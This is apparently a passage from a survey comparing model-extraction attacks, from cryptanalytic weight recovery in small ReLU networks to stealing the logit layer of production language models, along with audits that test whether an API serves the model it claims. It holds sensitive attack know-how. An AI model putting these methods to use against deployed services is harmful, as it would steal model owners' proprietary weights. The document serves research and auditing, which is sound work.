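In 2020, Carlini and colleagues scored end-to-end extractions of six networks and listed their results beside those of two earlier attacks, one by Jagielski and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer and one by Rolnick and Körding on deeper networks.

| Network | Attack | Queries | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | ε at δ = 0 | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2¹⁸·² | 2³·² | 2⁴·⁵ | 2⁻¹·⁷ |
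| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁹·² | 2⁻²⁸·⁸ | 2⁻²⁷·⁴ | 2⁻³⁰·² |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2²⁰·² | 2⁴·⁸ | 2⁵·¹ | 2⁻¹·⁸ |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2²¹·⁵ | 2⁻²⁶·⁴ | 2⁻²⁴·⁷ | 2⁻²⁹·⁴ |
| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 2²² | 2⁻¹⁰·³ | 2⁻³·⁴ | 2⁻¹² |
| 10-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁶ | 2⁻⁴²·⁷ | 2⁻³⁸ | 2⁻³⁶ |
| 10-20-20-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 2²⁵ | Failed | Failed | Failed |
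| 10-20-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁷·¹ | 2⁻⁴⁴·⁶ | 2⁻³⁸·⁷ | 2⁻³⁷ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁷·⁸ | 2⁻³¹·⁷ | 2⁻²³·⁴ | 2⁻²⁷·¹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁸·⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁵·⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ | 2⁻³⁹·⁷ |

On the 784-32-1 network at δ = 10⁻⁹, the older attack has an ε of about 9.2 and the newer one has an ε of about two billionths, which is smaller by a factor of 2³², or about four billion. The newer attack used roughly 600,000 queries, and the older one used roughly 300,000.

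According to the paper's abstract, its copies are 2²⁰ times more precise and take 100 times fewer queries. The table shows that the precision figure is an underestimate and that the query figure applies only to the networks with two hidden layers. On the 10-10-10-1 network, the newer attack needed 64 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's. On the 10-20-20-1 network, it needed about 240 times fewer, and the older attack still failed.

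Extraction can be less accurate for a smaller network than for a larger one. The 40-20-10-10-1 network has about a quarter as many weights as the 80-40-20-1 network, but its ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ is about 14,000 times larger. Depth is a likely cause, because the smaller network has three hidden layers instead of two and errors grow from layer to layer, but one network of each shape is too little evidence to be sure. The three-layer network also has the widest gap between its two scores. Its ε at δ = 0 is about 315 times its ε at δ = 10⁻⁹, perhaps because bounds on the worst-case error tend to become looser with depth.

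### Perfect label agreement with large errors

Jagielski and colleagues reported much better results for their attack in their own paper. For MNIST classifiers with about 25,000 parameters, their copies assigned the same label as the victim on all 10,000 test images, averaged over five extractions. At 100,000 parameters, the copies' labels differed from their victims' on two images in 10,000.

This is compatible with the ε of 9.2 in the 2020 table because both the networks and the tests were different. Jagielski and colleagues copied digit classifiers, while the 2020 networks have a single output. The 2020 score is the largest error over a billion random inputs, whereas label agreement on test images only requires the errors on ordinary digits to be too small to change the predicted class.

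A copy can agree with the victim on every test image even though some of its parameters are clearly wrong, and Jagielski and colleagues found a fault in their attack that could produce this combination. About one time in 10,000, the attack measures a slope incorrectly and gets one weight badly wrong. It then uses that weight to calculate the neuron's bias, so the bias is also wrong, which affects the neuron on every input that activates it. A network with 25,000 weights would have two or three such errors on average. In the 2020 table, the largest weight error for this attack is 2⁻¹·⁷, or about 0.31, which fits this explanation.

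Agreement between a copy and its victim can vary a lot between runs. Jagielski and colleagues mention one copy with 128 hidden neurons that matched its victim on only 80% of predictions. That run cannot be one of the five behind the 99.98% average for 100,000 parameters, because a single 80% result would lower that average to 96% or less.

They repaired this copy by keeping the recovered first-layer weights, adding a correction to the biases, and training the correction and the output layer on the victim's outputs. Agreement rose from 80% to 99.75%. With the repair, MNIST copies reached 100% agreement at 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, 99.95% at 200,000, and 99.31% at 400,000. Because the repair fits the copy to data like the test images, these figures do not show how much the repair reduces error on random inputs.

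### Larger networks with part of the answer supplied

The 2020 attack recovers each layer in two steps. Signature extraction finds a neuron's incoming weights up to an unknown factor, and sign extraction then determines whether that factor is positive or negative. The original sign extraction method can take time exponential in the number of neurons, which is why the deeper networks in the 2020 table are small.

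Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this step with methods that run in polynomial time. They tested them on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* points out that these experiments assumed the attacker had already recovered all the signatures, so they do not show that the attack could recover 1.2 million parameters from queries alone.

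With the signatures supplied, the method recovered almost all the signs. *Navigating the Deep* repeated the test on the same architecture with a limited budget of a million critical points. The main method, the neuron wiggle, got 15 of 1,792 signs wrong in layers two to eight, a success rate of over 99%. However, a single wrong sign typically makes signature extraction fail in the next layer. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the method got 44 of 56 signs right and recovered every sign in only two of the seven layers tested. An end-to-end attack that relied on this method alone would have stopped at the second layer, where one of the eight signs was wrong.

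*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, by Foerster and co-authors, combined the two steps into an end-to-end attack. According to the hard-label paper by Carlini and colleagues, the attack's targets had at most 100 hidden neurons in two layers. Foerster and co-authors found that signature extraction was the main obstacle in deeper networks. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. For each of these tests, they gave the attack perfect copies of all earlier layers and ran it for 36 hours.

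This result undermines the assumption behind the 1.2-million-parameter figure. If signature extraction fails at the fourth layer, an attacker cannot go on to find the signs in later layers, even with a better method for finding them. The failure was on narrow networks, so signature extraction might still work on the 256-neuron layers that Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied, but their experiments did not show that it would.

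### Partial copies of eight-layer networks

*Navigating the Deep* improved both steps and ran them end to end on three networks. Each has eight hidden layers of equal width, and the paper writes eight layers of eight neurons as 8⁽⁸⁾. The CIFAR-10 network has one output in the paper's introduction but ten in its results. The table compares the end-to-end runs with assisted runs, in which each layer was extracted using perfect copies of the layers before it. Coverage is the share of random inputs on which no missing weight matters.

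| Network | Coverage, assisted | Coverage, end to end | End-to-end score (relative ε, δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | 91.75% | 73.47% | (3.64 × 10⁻⁴, 0.26) |
| MNIST, 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | 74.12% | 74.82% | (2.96 × 10⁻⁵, 0.25) |
| MNIST, 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 71.35% | No complete copy | None |

The CIFAR-10 copy's output is within 0.04% of the victim's on about 73% of inputs. The score sets no limit on the error for the remaining quarter or so. The exact δ is 0.265, which explains why some figures in the paper imply 0.26 and others 0.27.

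Assisted results can be very misleading, as the third network shows. When supplied with the earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every layer. Run end to end, it recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in layer seven, too imprecisely to determine their signs, and it never reached layer eight.

Extracting a deeper network also took far more queries. The CIFAR-10 network took about 930 million queries and nineteen and a half hours. The 784-32-1 network from 2020, which has almost the same number of weights but only one hidden layer, took about 600,000 queries.

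### The missing weights

The CIFAR-10 copy has 99.90% of the weights that can affect the output, and the smaller MNIST copy has 99.68%. Their coverage is much lower because the missing weights are in important places. In the smaller MNIST network, about 93% of the weights are in the first layer, which the attack recovered completely. The missing weights, about 21 in total, are all in layers five to eight, where the attack recovered between 85% and 93% of the weights that can affect the output.

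A weight affects the network's output only when the neurons at both ends are active. *Navigating the Deep* calls a weight effective if both are active for some input in the domain, and sorts the effective weights that the attack misses into two kinds.

**Query-intensive weights** are weights the attack could have recovered with a more thorough search. The attack learns a neuron's weights at that neuron's critical points, but each weight can be measured only at critical points where the neuron at its other end is active. If such points are rare, a limited search may miss them all. Most of the CIFAR-10 copy's loss of coverage comes from one such weight in layer four, which matters on 23% of the domain.

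**Unreachable weights** stay hidden however many critical points the attack collects. Suppose the first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 2), and a neuron in the second layer computes

g = ReLU(w·h₁ + h₂ − 1)

with w ≥ 0. The only critical point of g is at x = −1. There h₁ is 0, so the attack learns nothing about w. But w matters whenever x is positive. At x = 3, g is 4 if w = 0 and 7 if w = 1. The victim's outputs do contain information about w, so a different method might recover it. In the smaller MNIST copy, one unreachable weight in layer seven matters on 11% of the domain and causes a sharp drop in coverage.

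*Navigating the Deep* tested the effect of more searching by doubling the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000, with the earlier layers supplied. In the smaller MNIST network, the number of missing query-intensive weights fell from 11 to 5, but all 8 unreachable weights remained, and coverage rose only from 74.12% to 74.78%. In the larger MNIST network, which had no unreachable weights, the number of missing weights fell from 25 to 7, and coverage rose from 71.35% to 79.53%.

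Around 100 weights in each network were not effective at all, about as many as one or two hidden layers contain in the narrower networks. A copy does not need these weights, so counting recovered weights can make an attack look worse than it is. The count can also make an attack look better than it is, because the first layer is large and easy to recover. Coverage avoids both problems, though it could be higher or lower on real images than in the large box that the paper samples.

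### Extraction from labels alone

Chen and colleagues made the first functionally equivalent extractions in the hard-label setting in 2024. They scored the copies at δ = 0, allowing each copy's outputs to differ from the original network's by a constant factor.

Their victims include networks with about 100,000 parameters, but none has more than four hidden neurons. The 25120-4-1 network reaches 100,489 parameters only because it has so many inputs. The 784-128-1 network from 2020 has almost the same number of parameters and 32 times as many neurons. For this attack, neurons are what count, since the amount of computation grows in proportion to

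n·2^(n² + n + k)

for n hidden neurons in k layers. With four neurons in one layer, this is about eight million. With ten, it is about 2.6 × 10³⁴.

Chen and colleagues also trained ten classifiers with two hidden neurons each, five to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits and five for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. With the more precise boundary search, ε ranged from 2⁻¹²·⁰ to 2⁻²⁰·⁶ for the MNIST networks and from 2⁻¹²·³ to 2⁻¹³·⁶ for the CIFAR-10 networks.

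Chen and colleagues used the same method and settings to attack five MNIST networks with the same architecture. The copy that separates 6 from 7 still has an ε almost 400 times larger than the copy that separates 0 from 1, and they found no clear explanation. If two papers attack different networks, a similar gap between their scores may have nothing to do with the quality of their attacks.

Such differences barely change label agreement. For the 25120-4-1 network, a coarser search gave a copy that matched the victim on 99.98% of a million random inputs, with an ε of about 0.13. The finer search raised agreement to 100% and made ε about 1,000 times smaller. Agreement is also high partly because the attack discards candidates with low agreement.

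In their hard-label paper, Carlini and colleagues report extracting a far larger network in polynomial time. It is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They estimate that the method of Chen and colleagues would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps for the same network. The new attack looks for critical points indirectly, by following the decision boundary until the boundary changes direction, which happens where it meets a neuron's switching surface.

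*Navigating the Deep* reports that the fourth hidden layer of this network is very contractive, which prevents the problems that usually block extraction beyond the third layer. The result may therefore not carry over to other networks of the same depth. Carlini and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones by network size and running time but do not list ε. They also credit Canales-Martínez and colleagues with a network of about 1.25 million parameters, without separating assisted results from end-to-end ones.

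Results from 2026 are more mixed. Ito and colleagues ran a hard-label attack end to end and found over 98% label agreement on 100,000 Gaussian inputs. Chen, Tang and co-authors recovered only 26 of 64 third-layer neurons with their algebraic attack, but counting neurons is a stricter test than measuring label agreement, because a copy can lack neurons that rarely affect the label and still match on most inputs.

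### Other architectures

Scores for other kinds of network are also hard to compare with those from 2020. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* calculates ε from the largest error over all the outputs, so in a network with ten outputs, a large error in any one of them makes ε large.

For LeNet-5, Chen, Tang and co-authors report only the share of weights recovered, which was 93.33% in the first fully connected layer. Readers can't infer from such a figure the share of inputs on which the copy would work, as the results for the eight-layer networks show.

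The attack by Shen and colleagues has to recover the architecture as well as the weights, and ε does not measure this extra work.

### Which results can be compared

The table brings together representative results. "Cube or ball" refers to the two descriptions of the domain in the 2020 paper.

| Work and victim | Answers | Domain | Metric | Score | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, MNIST classifier with 25,000 parameters | Probabilities or logits | 10,000 test images | Label agreement | 100% | End to end |
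| Jagielski and colleagues, 784-32-1, as scored in 2020 | Raw output | Cube or ball | Absolute ε, δ = 10⁻⁹ | 2³·² | End to end |
| Carlini and colleagues, 784-32-1 | Raw output | Cube or ball | Absolute ε, δ = 10⁻⁹ | 2⁻²⁸·⁸ | End to end |
| Carlini and colleagues, 80-40-20-1 | Raw output | Cube or ball | Absolute ε, δ = 10⁻⁹ | 2⁻⁴⁵·⁵ | End to end |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 | Raw output | Does not apply | Correct signs | Almost all | Assisted: signatures supplied |
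| *Beyond Slow Signs*, 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | Raw output | Does not apply | Neurons in layer four | 6 of 16 | Assisted: earlier layers supplied |
| *Navigating the Deep*, 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | Raw output | Box of radius 1,000 | Relative ε, δ = 0.26 | 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ | End to end, some weights missing |
| *Navigating the Deep*, 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | Raw output | Box of radius 1,000 | Relative ε, δ = 0.25 | 2.96 × 10⁻⁵ | End to end, some weights missing |
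| Chen and colleagues, 2024, five MNIST networks, 784-2-1 | Label, two classes | As in the 2020 paper | ε up to a constant factor, δ = 0 | 2⁻¹²·⁰ to 2⁻²⁰·⁶ | End to end |
| Carlini and colleagues, hard label, 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 | Label, ten classes | Does not apply | Parameters recovered | 935,370 | Reported as complete |
| Chen, Tang and co-authors, 2026, hard label | Label | Does not apply | Neurons in layer three | 26 of 64 | One layer |
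| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 100,000 Gaussian inputs | Label agreement | Over 98% | End to end |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2026, two smallest synthetic victims | Label | 5,000 fresh inputs | Label agreement | 98.9% to 99.92% | Tested with and without the victim's weights |

The two scores for the 784-32-1 network are the easiest to compare because they share an architecture, a domain and a metric. The same is true of the other pairs in the 2020 paper. Comparing the 784-32-1 and 80-40-20-1 scores is less informative because the networks differ in depth, width and number of inputs.

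*Beyond Slow Signs* and *Navigating the Deep* also both report results for layer four of the 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 network, with the earlier layers supplied. *Beyond Slow Signs* recovered 6 of the 16 neurons, or 37.5% of the layer's weights, while *Navigating the Deep* recovered 99.61% of the effective weights. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

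The ε of 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ from *Navigating the Deep* cannot be ranked against the 2⁻²⁸·⁸ from 2020, because one is a relative error and the other is absolute. The first also excludes the worst 26% of inputs, while the second excludes only one in a billion. If the errors followed a bell curve, this difference in δ alone would change ε by a factor of about five. When weights are missing, the errors do not follow a bell curve, and the factor could be far larger.

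Chen and colleagues' 2024 scores use the same δ as the 2020 bounds, but the two can be compared only after dividing by the constant c. Even then, the 2024 victim networks are much smaller, with at most 4 hidden neurons, compared with at least 20 in 2020.

The label agreement percentages are not comparable either, since Jagielski and colleagues tested on ordinary digits and Ito and colleagues tested on Gaussian noise. To rank the two attacks, someone would have to run both on the same victim model and test the copies on the same inputs.

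## Language models, low precision and partial copies

Most of the networks in the previous section are small, compute in 64-bit arithmetic and always give the same answer for the same input. Deployed language models, by contrast, have billions of weights, usually compute in 16 bits or fewer, and can answer the same prompt differently from one request to the next. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

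### Models that do not match themselves

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008) apart, compared with 2⁻⁵² in 64-bit arithmetic, so the order of addition matters much more. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total, 1.0043, rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1.

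The order depends on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic every run would produce the same text. For one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, the text differed between set-ups on over 90% of the mathematics problems in MATH500 when the model ran in BF16, and on 2.2% when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

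Accuracy also varied across the 12 set-ups. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, another mathematics test, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, so the best and worst set-ups were at least 17 points apart.

A tiny change in the logits can alter the text a model generates. In one example, two runs agreed until the next token could be "know" or "have". The probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in the first run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, so the runs chose different words. The gap between the two logits was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step could account for the change.

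Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation that users see to batch size. A server's calculation is repeatable if it receives the same set of requests, but each user's request shares a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The lab sent one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter model, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All agreed for the first 102 tokens. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs match in full less than 8% of the time.

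### The smallest meaningful ε

Definition 1 assumes that f(x) is a single value. On these services the output also depends on the serving conditions c, such as the hardware and the batch, so f(x, c) would be more accurate. Two runs of the victim under different conditions can fail a test for (0, 0)-equivalence even though they use the same weights.

This variation also limits how small ε can be for a copy. Suppose the victim's output at x is u in one run and v in another. A copy with a fixed output at x must differ from at least one of these by |u − v|/2 or more. In the "know" and "have" example, a fixed copy must be wrong about the gap between the two logits by at least 0.06 in one of the runs. An ε of 2⁻²⁸·⁸, like that of the 784-32-1 copy from 2020, would be far below the model's own variation. A fair test would measure how much the victim's outputs vary between runs on the same inputs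 and report the result next to the copy's ε.

Providers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows their services. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of 34.35%. Thinking Machines Lab's method still gives different results on different types of processor, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses. Once a service is fully deterministic, f(x) is a single value again, so exact equivalence has a clear meaning.

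### When the output is sampled text

Many services pick each token at random according to its probability, so even a perfect copy would produce different texts. Equivalence then has to be a property of the output distributions. If P(y | x) is the probability that the victim answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the copy, exact equivalence requires

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x and y

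Comparing greedy answers is a weaker test because it checks only the most likely token at each step. A copy that doubles all of the victim's logits gives the same greedy answers, but its sampled text is less varied.

Small logit errors can add up over a long text. If each logit is off by at most ε, each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε, and the log-probability of a T-token text is off by at most 2εT. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the probability of any 1,000-token text is accurate to within about 0.2%. With ε = 0.01, the error bound grows to a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

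Someone who sees only sampled text can't read off these probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistical test instead. The tester chooses a distribution over prompts, collects answers from both services and tests whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. The test's main statistic counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

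D = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2·(average matches between P and Q)

Suppose the answers are one token long, and the victim answers "yes" half the time and the copy 90% of the time. Two answers from the victim match with probability 0.5, two from the copy with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. D is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the distributions were identical, D would be 0, apart from sampling noise. The tester works out which values of D this noise could produce and rejects equality if the observed value is in the top 5% of them.

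D can also be zero when the distributions differ. If the victim answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the copy chooses "yes" or "no" independently for each word with equal probability, both produce "yes" half the time in each position. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because tests that detect every difference may need many more samples.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits). The test was much worse at telling 16-bit versions from full-precision ones. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be expected to flag only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints.

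A test provides weaker evidence when it passes a service than when it flags one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests, none of which reliably detected 8-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three unofficial services, warns that a pass covers only the evaluated samples and does not certify that the service is faithful.

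### Allowing for honest differences

Testing for P = Q is too strict if honest providers use different hardware and settings, because a large enough sample would reveal a difference for nearly all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a service behaves like some legitimate configuration of the model. It adjusts for differences in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and then counts the unusual answers that remain. The threshold comes from a pool of legitimate configurations, so the test tolerates the variation among them. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and needed a few hundred requests to detect 10% substitution by another model.

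*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses the letters ε and δ, but with different meanings. Here ε is the share of requests that go to a substitute model, and δ is the chance that the audit misses it. If each substituted answer gives itself away with probability q, the number of requests needed is

m = ln(1/δ)/(εq)

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and q = 0.2, this is about 150. In the paper's tests, whether an audit could detect a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit one depended on the model and the prompts.

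### One layer of a deployed model

Another approach is to recover one part of a deployed model precisely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer computes the logits:

z(x) = W·g(x)

Here g(x) is a vector of h numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt, and W has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logit vectors all lie in an h-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects logit vectors for more than h random prompts can identify this subspace. Its dimension gives h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. A set of vectors that spans it gives W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G:

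W·g(x) = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g(x))

Carlini and colleagues show that the structure of a transformer in principle narrows G down to a rotation or reflection, but they have no efficient way to narrow it down. Low precision might help, because if the provider stores each entry of W in 4 or 8 bits, only one of the possible matrices should have every entry at an allowed value. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general.

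The attack's error is the root mean square difference between the true W and the extracted matrix, after applying the G that best matches the two. It was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the paper's tests on open models, the error for a randomly initialised matrix was 0.02, about 30 to 40 times larger.

Choosing the best G does not guarantee a good score. In the open model LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the best G would reduce the error of a random matrix by only about 7%.

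Even a perfect copy of W would not be a functionally equivalent model, because it cannot turn a prompt into logits without g. ε and δ are therefore undefined for it. In LLaMA 7B, W contains about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack past this layer. The older attacks on ReLU networks don't help either, partly because prompts consist of whole tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount. Language models also use other activation functions and components such as attention, which those attacks cannot handle.

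### A feed-forward block on its own

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked a component from inside the model. Many modern language models contain feed-forward blocks of this form:

y(x) = W_o·(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and σ is a smooth activation function. In the experiments, the attacker can send any vector x directly into the block and read y. A language model's API doesn't allow this, and working out the block's responses from the model's final outputs remains an unsolved problem.

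Shi and Fu measure the relative error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖/‖f(x)‖ on new Gaussian inputs and report its quantiles, each of which gives an (ε, δ) pair. They also compare the weights, measuring differences in units in the last place (ULPs). One ULP is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the storage format. The table shows two runs on the first block of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

| | 64-bit arithmetic | BF16 arithmetic |
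|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs covered, out of 1,024 each | 1,024 and 128 | 192 and 512 |
| Relative ε at δ = 0.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.046 |
| Relative ε at a smaller δ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ (δ = 0.01) | 0.077 (δ = 0.1) |
| Weights within one ULP | 84% to 97%, across six blocks | 6.4% |

The BF16 run recovered only 2.19% of the weights exactly. Besides differing in precision, the two runs covered different parts of the block, and the 64-bit run included extra refinement.

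A median can also hide serious failures. In the BF16 run, the median cosine between the matched rows of W_g was 0.99995, where 1 means the same direction. The lowest was 0.05, so at least one recovered row was almost perpendicular to its match.

### Why 16-bit networks are harder to extract

Attacks on ReLU networks measure changes in slope, which coarse rounding can hide. The slope of the earlier toy network, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, changes by 6 at x = 2. If the oracle rounds its outputs to BF16 and queries are spaced h = 0.001 apart, f(2.001) = 1.006 rounds to 1.0078, and the measured change is 7.8. With h = 0.0005, f(2.0005) = 1.003 rounds to 1, and the measured change is 0. A larger step helps, and Shi and Fu had to increase theirs from 0.003 to 5 when they rounded a block's outputs to BF16.

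Attackers struggle to recover 16-bit weights even when they have more information than queries provide. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates an attack that uses noise-free power measurements, called traces. These depend on each running total as a chip adds up a neuron's input. Even with 150,000 traces, the simulated attack did not recover every weight of a 16-bit image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

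Rounding is one of the main reasons. Between 8 and 16, numbers in the paper's 16-bit format are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 gives 8 after rounding. Two weights whose products with an input are 0.001 and 0.002 are therefore indistinguishable at that step.

The same rounding can hide errors in a copy. When the researchers changed one weight by one ULP, more than 80% of the running totals were correct again within a few additions. A copy with slightly wrong weights can therefore match a 16-bit victim exactly on some inputs.

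With only 5,000 traces, the copy was about as accurate as the victim, at roughly 84%. The paper suggests treating such copies as equivalent to the originals, but they are equivalent only in task accuracy.

### Copying a model by training on its outputs

An attacker can also train a new model on the victim's answers, which researchers call distillation. Carlini and colleagues describe this as approximate stealing. It ranks below functional equivalence as an extraction goal. The goal is fidelity if the attacker trains the copy to match the victim's answers or probabilities on chosen prompts, and closer to task accuracy if the attacker keeps only correct answers.

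Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate, and after 42 training steps their equality test detected the change in more than half of trials. This suggests that a distilled copy would rarely pass such a test. A copy that starts from different weights would probably be easier to detect, even if just as useful.

Attackers can also combine training with partial recovery. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 200,000 traces were not enough to extract all of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, so the researchers kept the recovered layers and trained the rest. The more layers they recovered, the less data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy. For language models, Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing a layer precisely is a greater threat than distillation.
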